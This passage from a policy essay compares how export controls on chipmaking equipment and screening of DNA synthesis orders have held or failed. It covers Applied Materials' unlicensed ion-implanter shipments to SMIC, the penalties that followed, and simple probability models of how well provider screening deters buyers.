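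Jason Gammack of Ansa writes in The Scientist that California's AB 1864 would require similar screening within the state. California's two-year legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, so if the bill hadn't passed by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again. A state law could also affect orders from outside California if large providers preferred to screen every order instead of identifying the Californian ones. It would have little effect on a small provider with no customers in the state.

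The EU proposal combines a mandate for European providers with a purchasing rule for researchers. Under the mandate alone, a researcher in Lyon could still order from a supplier outside the EU that doesn't screen orders. The purchasing rule gives foreign suppliers a reason to comply without the EU having to inspect or fine them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the act before it becomes law. RAND could not fully separate small firms' costs from those of large firms, so lawmakers have little evidence on which to base an exemption for small firms.

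### Would foreign providers screen to keep American customers?

Mehta and Hopkins argue that access to the American market may spread screening abroad without a treaty, by giving foreign providers an economic incentive to screen. The incentive requires only that a provider wants American orders and can't easily keep them without screening.

There is some evidence that purchasing rules influence foreign suppliers. Eurofins Genomics, part of a European group, declared that it complied with the 2024 framework although no European law required it to. However, the declaration cost little and doesn't show whether Eurofins changed how it screened. Certification under NSTM-6 will be a better test, since foreign suppliers will have to pay for verified software and submit to NIST's testing.

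The same formula applies abroad, but the federally funded share is likely to be smaller. A foreign provider with 100,000 orders a year might get 5 per cent of them from federally funded American laboratories and 10 per cent from other American customers. Under NSTM-6 it would lose 5 per cent of its orders by remaining uncertified, so with a threshold of 10 per cent screening would not pay. It would pay under a mandate covering the whole American market, because the provider would then lose 15 per cent. A mandate can therefore lead some foreign providers to screen when a purchasing rule would not.

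That provider might screen only its American orders, though. With the same costs as before, screening every order would leave it $200,000 a year better off than giving up the American market, while screening only American orders would leave it $370,000 better off. Unless the law makes access to the American market depend on screening every order, the provider has good reason to leave foreign orders unscreened. A pathogen built from unscreened DNA abroad could still reach the United States.

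NTI's proposed bill would cover sales to both American and foreign customers, which would avoid this problem for providers under American jurisdiction. A rule requiring a Chinese or Indian company to screen its domestic sales as a condition of selling to Americans would be harder to enforce. NIST could send disguised test orders from foreign addresses, but it would have to know which addresses the provider treated as foreign customers.

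Several governments acting together would create a stronger incentive than one alone. If a provider receives 6 per cent of its orders from buyers covered by an American rule and another 6 per cent from buyers covered by a European one, the combined 12 per cent exceeds the 10 per cent threshold, though neither share does by itself. This works only if one screening system satisfies both rules. If each rule required its own software, staff and audits at $200,000 a year, the threshold would rise to 15 per cent and the provider would give up both markets. Mehta and Hopkins recommend that the United States align its requirements with international standards, and they describe parallel efforts in Britain, New Zealand and the EU. For a foreign provider, that alignment could matter as much as how strict each rule is.

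American policy towards Chinese biotechnology could remove the incentive to screen among Chinese DNA providers, where it might be most useful. The White House budget office is due to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026 under the BIOSECURE Act, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The list will restrict those companies' access to federally supported business, and Rutgers already tells its researchers to avoid companies listed under the act. A Chinese provider that expected to be listed would have little reason to pay for certification, because it would lose most of its federally funded orders whether it screened or not.

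Congress may have good reasons unrelated to screening, such as links to the Chinese military, to exclude some of these companies. But excluding a company from the American market removes a reason for it to accept American inspection, and it can then ignore American standards and sell to everyone else. Chinese providers that stay off the list still have a stronger incentive to accept inspection, particularly as American drug companies can't quickly replace the Chinese research and manufacturing services they use.

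## Where have the controls held, and where have they failed?

A control can fail in scope, because the rule doesn't cover a dangerous sale, or in compliance, because a firm breaks the rule. Incentives can contribute to both. A firm that would lose money under a control may lobby for a narrower rule, and may later ignore the rule or interpret it in its own favour.

The two failures need different remedies. A longer list of controlled machines could stop Chinese factories from buying them lawfully, but deterring suppliers from unlawful shipments takes stronger enforcement, such as heavier fines for smuggling.

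Far more chipmaking equipment has reached China because the controls didn't cover it than through proven violations. In DNA synthesis, hardly any rules have bound the providers themselves, so most providers had no rule to violate.

### What equipment makers could lawfully sell

ASML had commercial reasons to dislike the ban on EUV sales to China, but after seven years there is no confirmed case of an EUV machine there. ASML denies ever shipping one, and although it has an interest in saying so, the behaviour of Chinese chipmakers supports the denial. They still rely on repeated DUV exposure for their best chips, which they would hardly do if they had EUV machines running in their factories. A single machine in a laboratory is harder to rule out.

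The control on immersion DUV was less successful, though not because ASML violated it. Chinese factories bought most of their machines lawfully, and those machines were enough to make advanced chips.

Other kinds of equipment show the same pattern. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, according to the *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Most of the machines needed no licence, and many still run in SMIC's factories.

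Lobbying explains only part of this. Equipment makers did get the nationwide ban on cryogenic etching machines dropped from the MATCH Act. But SMIC bought those 180 machines before American officials put it on their list of restricted companies, when they saw little reason to stop the sales. The firms' reluctance also did not prevent the EUV ban or the American rules of October 2022. Their lobbying seems to have affected the details of the controls more than whether governments imposed them.

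### How Applied Materials kept supplying SMIC

The clearest compliance failure among equipment makers is Applied supplying SMIC with ion implanters, machines that bombard wafers with ions. Applied made the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and normally shipped them straight to the customer.

In spring 2020 Applied Materials began to plan a second route, in case Washington restricted customers such as SMIC. Under this "dual-build" process, workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules and send them, along with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary would finish and test the modules, then ship them to China.

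On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to send SMIC many kinds of equipment, including implanters. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. That December BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, the US list of restricted companies, so Applied needed a licence to send it anything covered by American export rules. The first shipment from Korea left in March 2021.

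By June 2022 Applied had shipped the modules of 54 implanters to SMIC without a licence. It also tried to ship two more, one in November 2020 and one in July 2022. The 56 were worth $126.25 million. Freifeld and Ward, reporting for Reuters, describe all 56 as illegal shipments, but BIS counted two of them as attempts in its order.

Applied settled on 11 February 2026. It admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. BIS (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty it has imposed and says the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company. Applied must also audit its export compliance twice. The company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their related inquiries.

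Applied's staff had concluded that the work in Korea made the implanters foreign products, outside American export controls. They relied on "substantial transformation", a customs test for where a product comes from, and gave a lot of weight to the hours of labour in Korea. Export control law contains no such test. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when an order met their checklist.

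BIS describes this as a misunderstanding of the law, so it is hard to call the case plain smuggling. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials* criticizes BIS for rejecting Applied's test without offering a clear standard for when a product becomes foreign. But some of the facts look bad for Applied under any interpretation. One kind of module was stored in Korea and then shipped to China unmodified. Applied used the Korean route only for SMIC and continued to supply every other implanter customer from Gloucester. It was also asking BIS for licences to ship the same kind of equipment directly.

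In January 2021 a manager at Applied warned in an internal message that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". Applied expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter revenue, and estimated that losing SMIC altogether would cost it more than $1 billion a year. It also expected the loss to be permanent, because SMIC would rebuild its supply lines around foreign machines.

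A control that covers one supplier but not its foreign rivals can therefore weaken compliance as well as cause resentment. If the restriction had also covered Applied's foreign rivals, SMIC would have had nowhere else to buy, and Applied would have had less reason to hurry. ASML faces no such pressure over EUV, because no competitor can take the order.

Reluctance may also have affected how Applied read the law. The company could have broken it without anyone deciding to, if employees preferred the interpretation that kept a customer and stopped looking for a better one.

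### Was the penalty large enough?

Suppose a firm makes an illegal sale worth V and keeps a fraction m of it as profit. If the chance of being caught is q and the fine is twice the value of the sale, the expected fine is 2qV. The sale then pays whenever mV is greater than 2qV, or:

q < m/2

At an illustrative profit margin of 50 per cent, an unscrupulous firm gains from breaking the controls if its chance of being caught is below 25 per cent.

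The fine deters even less if the sale also keeps a valuable customer. Applied thought it might lose more than $1 billion a year in sales to SMIC. At the same illustrative margin, one year of those sales would earn $500 million, about twice the maximum fine. A firm that expected to lose the customer by refusing the sale could therefore profit from going ahead, even if it were certain to pay the fine. There is no evidence that Applied made this calculation, and since its staff thought the shipments were lawful, they may not have expected a fine.

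Losing the right to export would be a much greater threat than a fine. BIS imposed a three-year export ban on Applied but suspended it on condition that the company pays its fine on time and completes its audits. Applied had revenue of $25.8 billion in fiscal 2022, about 90 per cent of it from abroad, so a ban could cost it many times the fine. A ban would also hurt chipmakers in friendly countries that depend on Applied's machines. Firms may reasonably doubt that the US government would enforce one against a major supplier.

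The penalty also came late, almost five years after the first shipment from Korea, and BIS's order doesn't bring any machines back. The government wants to limit what SMIC can make, and catching the breach in 2021 would have done more to achieve that than a record fine in 2026.

Washington has also punished foreign companies. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reports that Bosch of Germany agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of illegal sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024. Those sales did not involve chipmaking machines, but the case shows that American law can reach a European supplier. The fine was half the value of the sales, whereas Applied paid twice the value of its sales. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* mentions a January 2026 penalty against Exyte under the same re-export rules as Applied's.

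CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach for exporters have slowed. The slowdown matters if Applied really did misread the law, because fines discourage deliberate violations, but a firm that misunderstands a rule needs it explained before it ships the goods.

Enforcement cases also show only the minimum extent of breaches, since they include only what officials found and could prove. Even so, lawful sales probably did much more for China's chip industry. Chinese buyers spent over $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, more than a hundred times the value of the implanters that Applied shipped unlawfully. These figures cover different machines and years, but undiscovered breaches would have to be enormous to match the lawful sales.

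### How many synthesis providers screen?

Nobody knows what share of synthesis providers screen their orders. The 69 known screeners in the IBBIS survey are about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,000 listed companies that RAND uses as the total, or at most 10 per cent of the more than 700 known providers that Zakaria and colleagues use.

On RAND's count, the share of companies that screen could be anywhere between 7 and 98 per cent, because only 16 are known not to screen and most companies' practices are unknown. Neither extreme is likely, since some companies surely screen without advertising it, and some researchers interviewed in 15 African countries had seen little or no screening from their suppliers.

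Coverage looks much better when measured by sales. RAND cites an estimate that five IGSC members (GenScript, Thermo Fisher, Twist, IDT and Eurofins) account for 45 to 50 per cent of the world's gene synthesis revenue. ChinaTalk writes that firms with roughly 80 per cent of global capacity already screen, but RAND traces that figure to a 2009 statement by the IGSC itself and says nobody has verified it.

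The share of sales covered by screening mainly reflects orders from ordinary customers. Someone who wants to avoid screening will look for a company that doesn't do it, however few orders that company fills, so for that buyer the number of such companies matters more than their market share.

Estimates of where DNA synthesis providers are located depend on which companies are counted. ChinaTalk says China has about 34 per cent of the world's providers, and IFP says it has 33 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) uses a wider category that includes any company making custom DNA or RNA of any length in its own country. It counts 31 in India and says this is about 9 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 340.

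| Country or region | Makers of custom DNA or RNA of any length | Makers of gene-length DNA |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 111 (about 32%) | about 50 (25%) |
| China | 77 (about 22%) | about 66 (33%) |
| India | 31 (about 9%) | no figure |
| European Union | no figure | about 22 (11%) |
| World | about 340 | about 200 |

On these figures, most Chinese providers make whole genes, while more than half of the American ones make only shorter pieces. This would explain why China's share of the world's providers is reported as both 34 per cent and 22 per cent. ChinaTalk's figure is probably for providers of gene-length DNA, the more worrying product.

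The counts aren't precise, though. RAND estimates that the EU has around 150 providers of custom nucleic acids, but the wider count includes only about 125 companies in all countries outside the United States, China and India combined. RAND may have included foreign companies that sell in Europe.

India's screening gap may be wider than China's, where some of the largest providers screen voluntarily. Namdeo and Ameneiros found that the Indian companies they surveyed generally don't screen sequences, and that none belongs to the IGSC. Another 21 Indian firms resell DNA, often from large American suppliers that may already have screened the order. India requires licences to export some dangerous genetic material, but no law requires providers to check orders from domestic customers.

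These failures occur mainly because the controls cover too little. An Indian provider that ships a domestic order without screening it breaks no screening rule, because none applies. Support from firms at a chokepoint can achieve little by itself. Leading American providers have wanted binding rules for years, yet the US government issued only voluntary guidance in 2010 and still regulates mainly through the buyers it funds.

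Independent tests have also found inadequate screening at many DNA synthesis providers, including some that claim to screen. Even a provider that wants to screen may have weak software, overworked staff, or a poor understanding of what counts as dangerous.

### One reluctant firm or thirty willing ones

The number of firms can matter more than their attitude. Suppose that one reluctant firm controls a product, and the chance that it complies fully is 0.95. For another product there are thirty willing firms, and each has a 0.99 chance of complying. The chance that all thirty comply is:

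0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

If thirty willing firms each comply with a probability of 0.99, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one gap, compared with 5 per cent for the single reluctant firm. Each of the thirty would have to comply with a probability of about 0.998 for the group to be as safe as the reluctant firm. At 0.99 each, a group of only five willing firms would be about as safe as the reluctant one.

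These probabilities are invented, and the result assumes that the firms fail independently and that the buyer can find whichever firm has failed.

Firms that use the same software or the same list of dangerous sequences may fail together. Suppose half of each firm's 1 per cent risk of a gap comes from a shared fault and half from its own mistakes. The chance that at least one of the thirty firms has a gap then falls from 26 to about 14 per cent. But if the shared fault occurs, all thirty have the gap, so a buyer doesn't have to search for a firm that does.

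The second assumption matters even more. A buyer who can't tell which firm has failed, and who dares to try only once, has a 1 per cent chance of success with the thirty willing firms and a 5 per cent chance with the reluctant one, which reverses the comparison. The outcome therefore depends on how many times the buyer can try. If a refusal has no consequences, the buyer can keep trying until he or she finds a firm that has failed, but if a firm reports the attempt and the police act on it, there may be no second chance.

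| What the buyer can do | Gets past one firm at 0.95 | Gets past thirty firms at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Find any firm that fails | 5% | 26% |
| Find any firm that fails, with half the risk shared | 5% | 14% |
| Try one firm at random, once | 5% | 1% |
| Keep trying, but one refusal in five ends the attempt | 5% | 4.8% |

IFP uses similar reasoning to argue that one careless provider doesn't undo the work of all the others. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police recover stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. IFP argues that uncertainty about which providers screen could deter attackers in the same way.

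The comparison has a weakness, because car thieves steal many cars. If 2 per cent of cars carry a transmitter, a thief who steals 50 has about a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one of them. An attacker seeking DNA may need only a few orders, so a small risk on each adds up to less. An attacker might fear arrest more than a car thief does, but could also be more determined.

Even if IFP's targets were met, screening would still rely heavily on deterrence. The IFP authors, who work at Sentinel Bio, share its goal of more than 80 per cent coverage and also want 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent of providers screen and nine in ten of those do it well, a buyer who picks a provider at random has a 28 per cent chance of getting a dangerous order through. If the buyer can keep trying, and half of all refusals lead to an arrest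 or scare the buyer off, the chance of eventual success is about 44 per cent. These estimates leave out people who never try because they fear detection, which is the effect IFP stresses. The authors acknowledge that some risk would remain even at 90 per cent coverage.

Keeping attackers unsure about who screens also conflicts with the purchasing rules meant to spread screening. A laboratory that must buy from certified suppliers under NSTM-6 has to know which ones are certified, and an attacker could find out too. IFP warns that a public list of companies that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. But it also knows of at least one German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because customers wanted to qualify for American federal grants. Certification can lead more firms to screen while making those that don't easier to find. A mandate avoids much of this conflict, because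 a buyer has to assume that every provider in the country may screen.

A single gap in the controls can do more harm in DNA synthesis than in chipmaking equipment. A chipmaker needs many machines of many kinds to run a factory, so one illegal shipment adds only a little capacity, and equipment controls can slow China down even if some machines get through. One unchecked DNA order could, at worst, contribute to a pandemic, so screening may have to stop nearly every dangerous order to be worth much against a determined attacker.

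A single firm's decisions about different shipments aren't always independent. Applied's staff made one wrong decision about the law and repeated it 54 times. If a sole supplier misreads a rule, everything it ships may be affected until somebody notices.

### Number, visibility and state power

A control's success depends on the attitude of the firm at the chokepoint, but also on how many firms must comply, how easily officials can notice a breach, and how much power the state has over the firm. The table gives a rough judgement for four products.

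| Product | Holder's attitude | Firms that must comply | Would officials notice a breach? | State power over the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Reluctant | One | Probably soon | Strong |
| Immersion DUV machines | Reluctant | Two outside China | Probably, for new machines | Strong, but the Dutch and Japanese governments set different rules |
| Ion implanters | Reluctant, with rivals ready to sell | Several | Not if the paperwork looks lawful | Strong |
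| Gene-length DNA | Leading firms willing, most others unknown | About 200 | Rarely | Weak in most countries |

The control on EUV has held, with every advantage except a willing firm at the chokepoint. Coverage of gene-length DNA is patchy, even though its leading firms are the most willing, and it has few of the other advantages. On this evidence, firms' attitudes seem to matter less than the other three factors combined. We can't tell from these cases which of the three matters most, because they tend to occur together. A product that only one firm can make is also likely to be large, expensive and easy for a government to watch.

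The implanter case helps to separate them a little. Applied was an American company selling multimillion-dollar machines to a customer that Washington had named, and BIS could fine it or stop its exports. Its own compliance staff approved the shipments. The breach was hard to see because it depended on a legal argument about where the machines came from. Large, expensive machines are easy to notice, but officials who knew that one had gone to SMIC would still have had to know how Applied built it to tell whether the shipment was illegal.

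In DNA synthesis, officials would struggle to tell when a provider has skipped a check, because the tube it ships looks the same either way. Unless someone audits the provider or places a test order, they may find out only after an attack. The problem is worse for short pieces of DNA because, according to IFP, up to five times as many companies make them as make longer pieces.

Borders also limit the state's power over providers. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that no binding global standard requires every provider to screen. The US biotechnology commission NSCEB (2024) warned that an American mandate by itself might push customers and providers towards countries without rules. Washington can regulate foreign equipment makers through the American parts and technology in their machines, but it has less power over a company in Hyderabad that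 makes DNA for a customer in Delhi.

The United States, China and the EU have about 70 per cent of the 200 gene-length providers between them, so mandates from these three governments could cover most of the industry. ChinaTalk adds that China may find customer checks easier than most countries do, because it already verifies the identity of most of its population. But the 60 or so companies elsewhere would still leave a gap.

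### What willing holders add

A firm's attitude matters most where a breach is hard to see. The Dutch government can refuse a licence for an EUV machine whether or not ASML agrees, but officials cannot check how carefully a DNA synthesis provider's biologists review every flagged order. A reluctant provider could run approved software, ask the customer one question, accept a vague answer, and keep perfect records of it all.

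Willing providers can also tell the police about people who try to buy dangerous DNA. A provider that rejects an order without reporting it protects itself but leaves the buyer free to try a competitor. In the earlier example, the thirty firms became as safe as the single one only when one refusal in five stopped the buyer from trying other firms.

Governments have not always made reporting easy. The providers that RAND interviewed had contacts in Britain and the United States but knew of nobody to call in the EU. They also didn't know what happened after they made a report. These gaps waste one of the main advantages of cooperative firms, and they would take very little to fix.

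Firms at a chokepoint can also improve the rules. When the International Gene Synthesis Consortium launched in 2009, an IDT executive said its founders had been consulting the FBI for more than three years. Providers now work with scientists and software developers in the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which gets part of its funding from industry members and has classified more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. IFP notes that no government has issued a standard that detailed. A regulator writing one without the firms would probably take longer and flag more harmless orders.

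Cooperation would help equipment controls too. Applied's engineers knew what happened in Gloucester and Korea, while BIS had to piece it together from internal documents years later. A company that wanted the control to work would have had good reason to ask BIS about the Korean plan before the first shipment. BIS might then have closed the gap in 2020 for Applied and any other toolmaker with the same idea.
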